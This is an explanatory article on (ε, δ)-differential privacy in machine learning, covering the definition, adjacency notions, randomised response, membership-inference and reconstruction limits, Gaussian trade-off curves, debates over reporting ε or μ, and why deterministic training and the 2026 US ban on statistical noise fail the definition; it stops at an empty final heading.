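# What (ε, δ)-differential privacy guarantees for a learning algorithm, and why training without clipping and calibrated noise falls outside it

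## What does (ε, δ)-differential privacy require of a learning algorithm?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on algorithms that use data about people. An algorithm meets the condition if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any possible result by no more than a limit set by two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). The US Census Bureau used differentially private algorithms to publish results of the 2020 census, and Google has used them to train the models that suggest the next word on phone keyboards.

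The condition arose because simpler protections failed. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) shows that a hospital cannot protect its patients just by refusing questions about individuals and answering only with totals. Suppose an outsider knows that Mr X is in a medical database, and asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait and then how many people not named X have it. Each answer is a count over a large group and looks harmless, but subtracting the second from the first gives 1 if Mr X has the trait and 0 if he does not, which is called a differencing attack. The hospital could try to spot and refuse such pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information, and if the questions can be complicated enough, there may be no procedure that reliably recognises an attack.

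Removing names from records does not help much. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes the best-known case. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, matched Massachusetts medical records without names to the voter roll by sex, zip code and date of birth, and found the governor's records for $20. Averages over many people can also reveal who is in the data. Genetic studies used to publish how common each gene variant was among patients with a disease. Anyone who had a person's genome could in principle use those frequencies to work out whether that person was one of the patients, and the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust closed public access to them. A trained model also summarizes many records, and that alone does not protect the people in them.

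### Training as a random function

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good ones. The developer picks a loss function, which measures how badly the model does on one record, and starts from random weights. The gradient of the loss on a record is a list with one number per weight, each showing how that loss would change if the weight increased slightly. Gradient descent averages the gradients over the whole dataset, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form, averages over a small random batch of records at each step instead.

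The definition of differential privacy treats the whole training procedure as one function A that takes a dataset D and returns an output A(D). In machine learning, the output is typically the final weights, as in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). Because A uses random numbers, two runs on the same data can produce different weights. Each dataset therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over models, and differential privacy limits how much one record can change that distribution.

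### The inequality

An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is zero or more and δ lies between 0 and 1. Adjacent datasets differ in one record; unless stated otherwise, one has a record that the other lacks. The set S can be any collection of outcomes, such as all the weights with which a model would correctly complete "Mr X's diagnosis is". P[A(D) ∈ S] is the probability that training on D produces an outcome in S. The factor e^ε limits how much one record can multiply this probability, and δ is a small allowance added to the resulting bound.

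Suppose ε = 1, δ is one in a million, and training without Mr X's record ends in S one time in a hundred. Training with his record can then end in S at most 2.72 times in a hundred. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so training with his record must end in S at least about 0.37 times in a hundred. For small ε, the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of roughly 10%. The factor rises to 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Vadhan (2017) explains in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* that the exponential form is convenient because exponents add when factors multiply.

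If ε and δ were both zero, the output would have the same distribution whatever the data, and the model could learn nothing. A very small ε has nearly the same effect. Replacing records one at a time can turn any dataset of n records into any other of the same size. Leaving δ aside, a guarantee that covers replacements lets each one change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so n replacements change it by a factor of at most e^(nε). If ε is far below 1/n, this factor is close to 1, and training on the real data gives nearly the same results as training on any other n records. To learn anything, the algorithm must therefore depend somewhat on each record, so ε cannot be as small as the error probabilities in cryptography.

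The two uses of "every" make the condition strict. The bound must hold for all adjacent pairs, including datasets that nobody will ever collect, so it must cover even the most unusual record added to the most revealing dataset. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices, or "coin flips". Dwork's *The Promise of Differential Privacy* explains that this is because the bound must hold for worst-case pairs. The bound holds regardless of where the data came from or what an attacker already knows, even if the attacker has every other record in the dataset.

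Differential privacy is therefore a property of a training procedure, not of a particular set of weights, and nobody can determine a model's ε by inspecting its weights. Good behaviour on typical records is also insufficient. Dwork and Roth do not dismiss the view that a method is adequate if it exposes "just a few" people, since the harms and benefits do have to be weighed, but they point out that unusual people may be the ones who need privacy most. Differential privacy is for those who reject that trade-off. However, Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove limits on how private and accurate a standard form of private training can be at once. They attribute those limits to the worst-case attacker that the definition assumes, not to the training algorithm.

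The inequality must hold for every set of outputs because, when δ > 0, checking single outputs can miss a complete loss of privacy. Vadhan gives the example of an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset along with a random whole number between 1 and 1/δ (rounded up). Each single output has probability at most δ, so the inequality holds for each one alone. It fails when S is the set of all outputs that contain the dataset, because S has probability 1 on that dataset and 0 on a neighboring one. When δ = 0 and the outputs are discrete, checking each output separately is enough.

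A deterministic algorithm cannot meet the condition unless it gives the same output on every dataset. If two datasets produce different outputs, then changing one into the other a record at a time must change the output at some step. The datasets before and after that step are adjacent, and some output has probability 1 on one and 0 on the other. The inequality would then require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for any δ below 1. The hospital's exact counts fail the condition for this reason.

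### Which datasets count as adjacent

The definition doesn't specify what a record is or what it means for two datasets to differ in one. A record may be a single training example or everything that one person contributed, and this choice is called the privacy unit. Whichever unit is chosen, three notions of adjacency (what counts as differing in one record) are in use. The last column of the table gives an example from Pillutla and colleagues, in which each record contributes a gradient between −1 and 1 and the algorithm sums the gradients.

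| Adjacency | How D′ differs from D | Dataset size | Largest change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove | One record more, or one fewer | Changes by one | 1 |
| Replace | One record exchanged for any other | Fixed | 2 |
| Zero out | One record exchanged for a null record with zero gradient, or the reverse | Fixed | 1 |

Add-or-remove adjacency fits the choice facing a person deciding whether to take part, and it suits the mathematics of random batches. But because adjacent datasets differ in size, the number of records also becomes secret, which complicates proofs about any algorithm that uses that number. Zero-out adjacency avoids this complication by keeping the size fixed and public. The null record contributes as little to training as an absent one, and researchers treat ε values under the two notions as comparable.

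Replace adjacency concerns a different secret. If everyone knows that a company trained a model on all its employees, membership is no secret, and what an employee wants to hide is the content of the record, such as a salary or a diagnosis. A replace guarantee covers this directly. At the same ε it is also a stronger promise, since it allows a bigger change to the data. An add-or-remove guarantee does imply a replace guarantee, but a weaker one. To see this, let D and D′ differ by a replacement, and let D₀ be the dataset with the record in question simply removed. Applying the inequality twice gives

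P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₀) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

So ε doubles and δ grows by a factor of 1 + e^ε. A guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ becomes ε = 2 and δ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is tolerable. A guarantee of ε = 8 with the same δ becomes ε = 16 and δ = 0.003, which gives little protection.

This general conversion often overstates ε, and a direct calculation for a specific algorithm can give a tighter bound. But the gap between the two notions is real. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 pictures with DP-SGD, the standard private form of SGD. For each measurement they trained 2,500 copies, half with a chosen record and half with a substitute designed to pull the model the other way, and then tried to tell the copies apart. When each batch included a large share of the pictures,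 they succeeded more often than the add-or-remove ε would allow, but stayed within the limit set by the ε calculated for replacement. Both calculations were correct, but most software libraries, including the widely used Opacus, report the add-or-remove figure, and a developer who wants to protect labels or attributes can easily overestimate the protection it guarantees.

Replacement adjacency has several names, which can make guarantees harder to compare. It is also called "substitution", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) calls it "edit" adjacency or "bounded" differential privacy. An ε is incomplete without its adjacency notion and privacy unit.

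### A worked example: randomised response

Randomized response, the simplest algorithm that meets the definition, predates it. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing or illegal conduct. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) presents a version with coins. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

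A person whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A person whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the corresponding ratio for saying "no" is also 3. Suppose two datasets differ only in one person's true answer (replace adjacency). Everyone else's answers have the same probabilities in both, so the probability of any complete list of answers changes by a factor of at most 3. Setting e^ε = 3 gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

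Anyone who says "yes" can attribute the answer to the coins, but the survey can still estimate how many people have done the thing in question. If a share p of the population has done it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say "yes", the best estimate of p is 30%. Among 10,000 respondents, the coins give the estimated number who have done it a standard deviation of about 87 people, or a little under one percentage point.

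Changing the coin's bias gives other values of ε. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 52.5%, barely better than a random reply. At ε = 5 it is 99.3%, which would leave a respondent little privacy.

### Pure and approximate privacy

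The guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy when δ = 0, often written with only the ε, and "approximate" when δ is positive. The difference matters most for outputs that are possible on one dataset but impossible on another. Pure privacy allows no such outputs, because e^ε times zero is still zero. Dwork points out that this rules out publishing raw data.

A positive δ allows such outputs. Suppose an algorithm picks one record uniformly at random from a dataset of n records and publishes it in full. The probability that the published record falls in a set S is the share of records that belong to S, and replacing one record changes that share by at most 1/n. The algorithm therefore satisfies (0, 1/n)-differential privacy under replace adjacency. With a million patients, it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶, even though it publishes one patient's whole file on every run.

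δ must therefore be far below 1/n. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) explains that, in the worst case, an algorithm exposes each record with probability δ, so the expected number of people exposed is nδ. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁹, that is 0.001. Vadhan wants δ to be smaller still, shrinking faster than any fixed power of 1/n, so that it can bound the probability of catastrophic failure.

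A small δ alone, without ε, does not give a useful guarantee. When ε = 0 and δ is at most 1/(2n), replacing all n records shifts the probability of any outcome by at most one half, so at least half of the time the output does not depend on the data. With a larger δ, an algorithm may publish a random record in half of its runs. The multiplicative factor e^ε allows a useful guarantee between these extremes.

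Despite these dangers, the definition allows δ because private training mostly relies on Gaussian noise, random values from a bell curve, which cannot give pure privacy. Suppose one record moves the centre of the curve from 0 to 1. At a point z, the ratio between the heights of the two curves is e^((2z−1)/(2σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation. This ratio grows without limit as z increases, so no finite ε covers every output. But large values of z are very rare, and a small δ can account for them. Ponomareva and colleagues call this a "graceful" failure, in contrast to a catastrophic one. With Gaussian noise, one can make δ as small as one likes by accepting a larger ε, and the algorithm never suddenly releases the dataset. One cannot tell from ε and δ alone which kind of failure an algorithm is prone to.

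### Post-processing

Once an algorithm has met the condition, nothing that anyone does to its output can undo the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the data. The proof is short. Let f be any fixed function of the output, T any set of its results, and f⁻¹(T) the set of outputs that f sends into T. Then

P[f(A(D)) ∈ T] = P[A(D) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] + δ = e^ε · P[f(A(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

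If f is itself random, the same line holds for each way its random numbers can fall, and so it holds on average.

The owner of a trained model can therefore compress the weights, fine-tune the model on unrelated data or let the public query it for years without changing ε and δ for the original records. The guarantee also holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because any attack on the model is another function f applied to its weights. The same result applies within a training run. SGD computes the weights from a sequence of gradients, so if the whole sequence is private, the weights are too, although the privacy losses of the separate steps accumulate. A developer can easily break the condition against reusing the data by accident. For example, a developer who trains twenty private models and keeps the one that scores best on the same records has used those records again,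 and the guarantee for a single run no longer covers the choice.

### Where the definition came from

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker who receives sufficiently accurate answers to many counting questions can rebuild almost an entire dataset. Any useful system would therefore have to limit the accuracy of its answers, and researchers began to look for a way to measure how much accuracy was safe. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published the pure definition in 2006. They called it "indistinguishability" and stated it for datasets that differ by replacing one record; the 2016 version of their paper switched to adding or removing a record. Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy", which Dwork first used in print in 2006. Dwork and four co-authors introduced the version with δ that same year, and private gradient descent followed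 in 2013. The inequality has not changed since 2006. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) states it in the same form and treats two datasets as adjacent if they differ by replacing one record.

The definition has lasted partly because it doesn't specify a method, and it makes no reference to gradients or noise. Dwork and Roth stress that differential privacy is "a definition, not an algorithm", and that many algorithms may satisfy it for the same task and ε, some far more accurate than others. In the survey of 10,000 people, randomised response at ε = ln 3 gives the estimated total a standard deviation of about 87 people. If the respondents trust someone to collect their true answers, that person can add them up and apply suitable random noise to the total alone, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3 people at the same ε.

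## What does the guarantee promise a person whose record may be in the training data?

The definition limits how much one record can change the probabilities of different models. Mr X, whose medical record may be in the training data, will care more about what someone could learn about him from the model. The connection is easiest to see with an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the training procedure and holds every other record. This attacker only wants to know whether Mr X's record was also in the training data. Researchers call this guess membership inference. As with the genetic studies, it can reveal a diagnosis if all the records come from patients with one disease. Attackers who know less can do no better, so a limit on this attacker covers them as well.

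### The limit on membership inference

The attacker has to decide between two explanations for the model. Either training ran on D, which includes Mr X's record, or it ran on D′, the same dataset without it. Any method of deciding answers "in" for some models and "out" for the rest. Let S be the set of models for which it answers "in". The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of answering "in" when the record was absent, or P[A(D′) ∈ S]. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of answering "in" when the record was present, or P[A(D) ∈ S]. Putting these names into the definition gives

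TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Nothing in this step depends on how the attack works, so the limit also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The "out" answers give a second limit. Applying the definition to the models outside S, with D and D′ swapped, gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that, conversely, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if it keeps every attack within both limits for all adjacent datasets. The definition is therefore equivalent to the limits on attacks, and an attack that reliably exceeds those limits disproves a claimed ε.

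The table shows what the limits allow at a false positive rate of 1%, with δ small enough to ignore. An attacker who ignored the model and guessed "in" at random 1% of the time would have a true positive rate of 1%.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest belief in membership, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

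At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of the people whose records were not used can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those whose records were. At ε = 8, the first limit is 2,981%, which has no effect because it exceeds 100%, and the second limit allows an almost perfect attack. The guarantee at ε = 8 therefore promises practically no protection against membership inference, at least for someone who knows only ε and δ.

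### What the attacker can come to believe

The last column of the table restates the guarantee in terms of belief, with δ set to zero. Suppose the attacker starts with some odds that Mr X's record is in the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the model equal the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the model's probability if the record was in to its probability if the record was out. Differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Even odds can therefore rise to at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The probability can also fall, but not below 1/(1 + e^ε), or 27% at ε = 1, so the attacker can't become sure that Mr X was absent either.

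How confident an attacker can become depends heavily on their starting belief. If they think there is a 0.1% chance that Mr X is in the data, seeing the model can raise this to at most 0.27% if ε = 1, but to 75% if ε = 8. Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* gives an example with ε = 5, where a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94%.

When δ is positive, no such limit can hold for every possible model, because a few very unlikely ones may reveal with certainty whether Mr X's record was in the training data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, showed how to state the guarantee in terms of belief for this case too, against attackers with any side information. All these limits concern the difference Mr X's own record makes, so they don't stop anyone from learning facts about whole populations that also apply to him.

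### Why the limit also covers the contents of a record

Many people would worry less about membership than about someone getting the record itself out of the model. The membership limit covers this as well, because a method that extracts records can double as a membership test. Suppose each patient has a random nine-digit number, and an attacker has a program that tries to read Mr X's number out of the model. The test answers "in" whenever the program prints the right number. If the model never saw Mr X's record, the program can only be right by luck, one time in a billion. This is the false positive rate, so with his record in the data the program succeeds with probability at most

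e^ε / 1,000,000,000 + δ.

At ε = 8 the first term is about three in a million. This ε allows nearly perfect membership inference, but it still gives good protection for a long random secret if δ is also small. It gives little protection for a secret with few possible values. Under a guarantee for replacing one record, an attacker choosing between two diagnoses that seem equally likely can guess correctly with probability up to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the same figure as in the table.

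Experiments also provide evidence that a large ε can hinder extraction. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a language model for which ε = 320 made extraction of training data 15 times less successful, and another in which even ε = 10⁹ noticeably reduced memorization. They attribute this to the attackers having to reconstruct a long piece of text with limited knowledge, whereas the attacker in the definition answers one yes-or-no question and knows everything else. In experiments, attackers closer to the one in the definition have come near the theoretical limit. Results like the one at ε = 320 are therefore reassuring only about the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack could extract more.

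### Trade-off curves

A single pair of ε and δ can make the protection look much weaker than it is. An algorithm that uses Gaussian noise satisfies the definition for many pairs at once, with a larger ε allowing a smaller δ. Each pair limits how well any attack can work, and all of these limits apply together.

A trade-off curve combines these limits. For every false positive rate, it gives the lowest false negative rate (the share of members that the test misses, or 1 − TPR) that any membership test can reach. If the model reveals nothing, the curve is the straight line on which the two error rates add up to 1. The further the curve falls below this line, the better the attacker can do. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines an algorithm as f-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets, the best attacker's curve lies on or above a chosen curve f. A single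 (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case in which f consists of two straight lines, one from each of the two limits above, cut off at zero.

Dong and his co-authors also singled out a family of curves with just one parameter, μ. Imagine a guessing game in which someone draws one number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on either 0 or μ, and the player has to say which. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling adjacent datasets apart is at least as hard as winning this game. The player's best strategy is to pick a cutoff and answer "μ" for any number above it, which gives the curve

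f(FPR) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve centred on 0 falls below x. A cutoff of Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) gives the required false positive rate, and a draw from the curve centred on μ falls below it with the probability shown.

Adding Gaussian noise to a number creates exactly this game. Suppose one record can change the number by at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. In the worst case, the attacker must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are half a standard deviation apart, so μ = 0.5. In general, μ is the largest change one record can make divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3, which they describe as basically non-private, an attacker can keep both error rates to about 7%.

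### How much a single pair can hide

Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives the example of an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise and satisfies ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose first that we know only these two numbers. If the attacker's two error rates both equal x, the limits require x + e²x ≥ 1 − δ. So x must be at least about 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, and an attack that is right 88% of the time seems possible.

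The noise that produces this pair has μ of about 0.5. An attacker who wants the two error rates to be equal puts the cutoff halfway between the two centres, at 0.25. Each error then has probability Φ(−0.25), or about 40%. A coin flip would be wrong 50% of the time, so the best possible attack is only slightly better than guessing.

The gap is even wider in real training. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) recalculates the guarantee for an image classifier that another team had trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The classifier's trade-off curve almost exactly matches the curve for μ = 1.57. Someone who knew only the (ε, δ) pair would have to assume that an attacker with a 10% false positive rate could catch nearly every member, but the true limit is 61%. At a 1% false positive rate, the limit is about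 22%, while the pair allows 99.97%. An attack that caught a fifth of the members with so few false accusations would still be serious, but the classifier protects members far better than the pair alone suggests.

Comparing two values of ε can also be misleading when they are reported at different values of δ. Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The first algorithm has μ = 1.31 and the second has μ = 1.26, so the second is slightly harder to attack at every false positive rate. The second has a higher ε because its δ is ten thousand times smaller. At δ = 10⁻⁵, its ε would be about 5.7. Developers often run into this problem because they usually set δ according to the size of the dataset, so the ε values of two models trained on different amounts of data can't be compared directly.

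### One limit for several kinds of attack

Trade-off curves also improve the limit on extracting a record's contents. Data protection guidelines mostly concern risks such as re-identification and inference, and researchers used to calculate these with separate formulas that often exaggerated them. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, found a single formula for all of them. Their attacker knows every record except Mr X's and has some idea of what his might contain, such as how common each diagnosis is. Without the model, the attacker's best guess would succeed with some probability, which they call the baseline. With the model, it succeeds with probability at most

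1 − f(baseline).

This is the membership limit with the baseline in place of the false positive rate. It applies to guessing one attribute of Mr X, to reconstructing all or part of his record, and to "singling out", or finding a description that fits only his record. Re-identifying someone requires singling them out.

The proof starts with a model trained without Mr X's record. That model contains nothing specific to him, so an attack on it can't beat the baseline. Adding his record can raise the probability of any outcome from p to at most 1 − f(p), by the definition of the trade-off curve f. The attacker doesn't know what Mr X's record contains, so the success rate is an average over all the records Mr X might have. Trade-off curves are convex, so this average also stays within the limit.

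Gomez and colleagues calculated the limit for a range of baselines and values of μ:

| Success rate without the model | Limit at μ = 0.5 | Limit at μ = 1 | Limit at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.33% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 76% |
| 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

The first row could describe an attacker guessing a random four-digit PIN. At μ = 1, the model can make a correct guess 33 times more likely, but the guess will still almost always fail. The last row could describe an attacker guessing a yes-or-no diagnosis, where the same μ lets the attacker be right 84% of the time.

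The new formula can give a much tighter limit than older ones. Kulynych and colleagues applied it to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, where ε is 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By a standard calculation from ε and δ, the published data could raise an attacker's chance of guessing an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. A more elaborate earlier method gives 73 points, and theirs gives 52. A tighter limit also lets developers add less noise for the same protection. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of text, and required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 points. With the new formula they needed about 20% less noise than with the older method, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

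They acknowledge that a developer can abuse the formula by assuming an attacker who starts out knowing very little, which makes the risk look small. When the attacker is hard to predict, as with a model that anyone can download, they recommend reporting the largest increase over all possible baselines, which is 38 points at μ = 1.

### The dispute over what to report

Gomez and colleagues want developers to report μ instead of a single ε and δ. A developer would use existing software to calculate the exact trade-off curve of a training run, then find the smallest μ whose curve never rises above the exact curve. This μ never overstates the protection, and anyone can compare it with another model's μ, even if the datasets differ in size.

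They also propose measuring how much information this loses by "regret", which is how far one must shift the exact curve down and to the left to bring it below the reported one. For the image classifier, regret is 0.1% with μ and 21% with the single pair. As a rule of thumb, they found that regret stays below 1% for DP-SGD with at least 400 steps and a noise multiplier of at least 2. When regret is below 1%, μ overstates the attacker's greatest possible advantage (TPR minus FPR) by at most two percentage points.

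μ doesn't describe every algorithm well. Randomised response has a trade-off curve made of straight lines, and at low false positive rates μ makes it look much less private than it is. If only one (ε, δ) pair is known for an algorithm, and δ is positive, no finite μ is guaranteed to hold, because the algorithm might occasionally publish a whole record. For report-noisy-max, a method of picking the most popular option from noisy vote counts, nobody has found a general formula for the curve. In these cases Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available alongside the usual ε and δ.

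A newer proposal, *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026), keeps the familiar scale of ε. The method fixes a false positive rate, finds the highest true positive rate that the original guarantee allows there, and reports the ε that would give the same limit with δ = 0. Terada, Ito and colleagues object to reporting either μ or a single (ε, δ) pair, since both can reverse the order of two algorithms when one uses Gaussian noise and the other uses Laplace noise, which has a different shape. The census redistricting data, officially at ε = 19.61, comes out at 4.25 for 1% false positives, 2.94 for 5% and 3.18 for 10%. The official figure therefore makes the guarantee look weaker than it is, but the guarantee is still weak against membership inference on any scale, since an ε of 2.94 at 5% false positives allows an attacker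 to identify up to about 95% of members.

### How small should ε be?

Machine learning researchers often treat an ε below 10 as acceptable. Ponomareva and colleagues, who helped establish this rule, describe ε ≤ 1 as strong protection and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable. Anything higher, they say, needs further evidence, such as tests with real attacks. They acknowledge that the rule was "undocumented but still widely used" and that 10 is attractive largely because complex models still work well at that level. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 looks weak, but they expect better mathematics to show that the true protection is stronger. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) repeats the three levels for synthetic data and notes that the lower two are not currently practical for training large models on text or images.

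Trade-off curves partly support the researchers' optimism, but not enough to justify the rule. With Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 10 corresponds to μ = 2. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate can then identify up to 37% of members, and one with a 10% rate can identify up to 76%. Dong and colleagues called μ = 1 borderline, and that corresponds to an ε of only about 4. This is close to what many of the experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) considered ideal. Others accepted values up to 10, and one accepted 20 for data with many attributes.

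Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, suggest that the data's owner instead start from the harm, by deciding how far an attacker's odds may rise, and then convert that limit into ε. For example, if a probability of 50% may rise to at most 60%, the odds may grow by a factor of at most 1.5, so ε must be no more than ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

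Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that the debate over numbers is partly a distraction, because privacy risk is hard to judge under any method and complaints about ε push organizations towards alternatives with no proven guarantee. On this view, only the order of magnitude of ε matters, and researchers should use trade-off curves and μ in their calculations but publish ε and δ, because most other guarantees can be converted into that form.

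One of Cyffers's examples shows why a large ε may be tolerable. Suppose people answer a survey by choosing one of 3,790 emoji, and randomised response reports the true choice 75% of the time. Here ε is 9.3, compared with 1.1 when there are only two options, as in the coin-flip survey, although a reply is equally likely to be true in both cases. This comparison assumes that the attacker has no idea which emoji someone chose. An attacker who had already narrowed the choice to two emoji and saw one of them reported would be almost certain of the answer, and differential privacy is meant to cover that attacker too.

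For the image classifier, the precision lost by converting μ to ε and δ is the difference between identifying 61% of members and identifying nearly all of them. Cyffers accepts that the conversion loses some precision but doesn't consider this serious. Publishing μ also has no drawback where it fits well, since anyone can calculate ε from it for any δ. Only someone who knows what kind of noise the algorithm used can recover μ from ε and δ.

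Cyffers's warning that a small ε can come from protecting less is better supported. Some guarantees cover only the labels in the training data and treat everything else about a person as public. Apple's first differentially private system allowed an ε of up to 16 per person per day, so the total grew without limit. Text models have a similar problem, because the standard method protects one fixed-length sequence at a time. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a guarantee for sequences of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) differs substantially from one for sequences of 128, even when ε and δ are the same. They ask developers to state the privacy unit, the adjacency definition, and whether the guarantee also covers the earlier runs used to choose the training settings.

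## Why does ordinary training fail the definition?

Ordinary training doesn't limit how much one record can change the model, and it adds no noise to hide the change. The clearest case is gradient descent that starts from fixed weights and uses the whole dataset at every step. Nothing in this procedure is random, so a dataset D always produces the same model, A(D).

Like the hospital's exact counts, such training fails the definition unless every dataset gives the same model. Let D′ be D without Mr X's record, suppose that A(D) and A(D′) differ, and let S contain only A(D). The definition then requires

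1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

So δ must be at least 1 for any ε, and every algorithm satisfies the condition at δ = 1, even one that publishes the whole dataset.

### One patient in a least-squares fit

For example, suppose a hospital uses a model with a single weight, y = wx, to predict how many days a patient will stay, y, from a severity score, x. Least-squares training sets w to the sum of all the xy divided by the sum of all the x², which minimizes the total squared error. Three patients with scores of 1, 2 and 3 stayed for 2, 4 and 6 days, so w = 28/14 = 2. Adding the record of Mr X, who has a score of 1 and stayed for 5 days, changes w to 33/15 = 2.2.

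An attacker who knows the other three records expects to see 2 if the hospital left Mr X out, so seeing 2.2 lets them conclude that he was included. If they also know Mr X's severity score, they can work out the rest of his record from the model, since 2.2 × 15 − 28 = 5 days.

With a million similar patients in the dataset, Mr X would move w by less than a millionth, but the model would still be different. The definition allows small differences in probability, not small differences between models. Rounding w hides his record only in some cases. Both fits give w = 2 to the nearest whole number, but if Mr X had stayed for 10 days, the fit with his record would give 38/15, or about 2.53, which rounds to 3, and the attacker would be certain again. Coarser rounding only changes which records change the rounded result. Clipping gradients without adding noise also fails, because it shrinks the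 change but leaves the training deterministic.

Some records don't change w. If Mr X had stayed for exactly 2 days, as the other patients' data predict, w would still be 2. Even so, the hospital's training fails the definition, because the inequality has to hold for every possible record.

### The same failure in official statistics

The same argument applies to any exact figure that depends on personal data. The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans "noise infusion" from the statistics of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures as a last resort. If they apply these methods by fixed rules, any release that depends on the data fails the definition, as the rounded w does.

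The order doesn't affect statistics already published, such as those from the 2020 census. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order responds to concerns that noise made the figures less accurate and less trustworthy. Desfontaines replies in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the statistics more useful than any other method that stopped outsiders from reconstructing individual records.

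Coarse totals can also leak individual values. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) imagines a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company, where every published employment total combines at least two businesses. Suppose one total covers the first town's brewery and the second town's bottler. Adding the total for all beer businesses in the first town and subtracting the total for both bottlers gives exactly twice the number of people who work at the first town's brewery. Fioretto and colleagues give a similar example with two tables that blur ages and zip codes so that every person matches at least three others. Someone who knows that a particular woman is in both tables can find her credit score by comparing them.

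### Does a random seed help?

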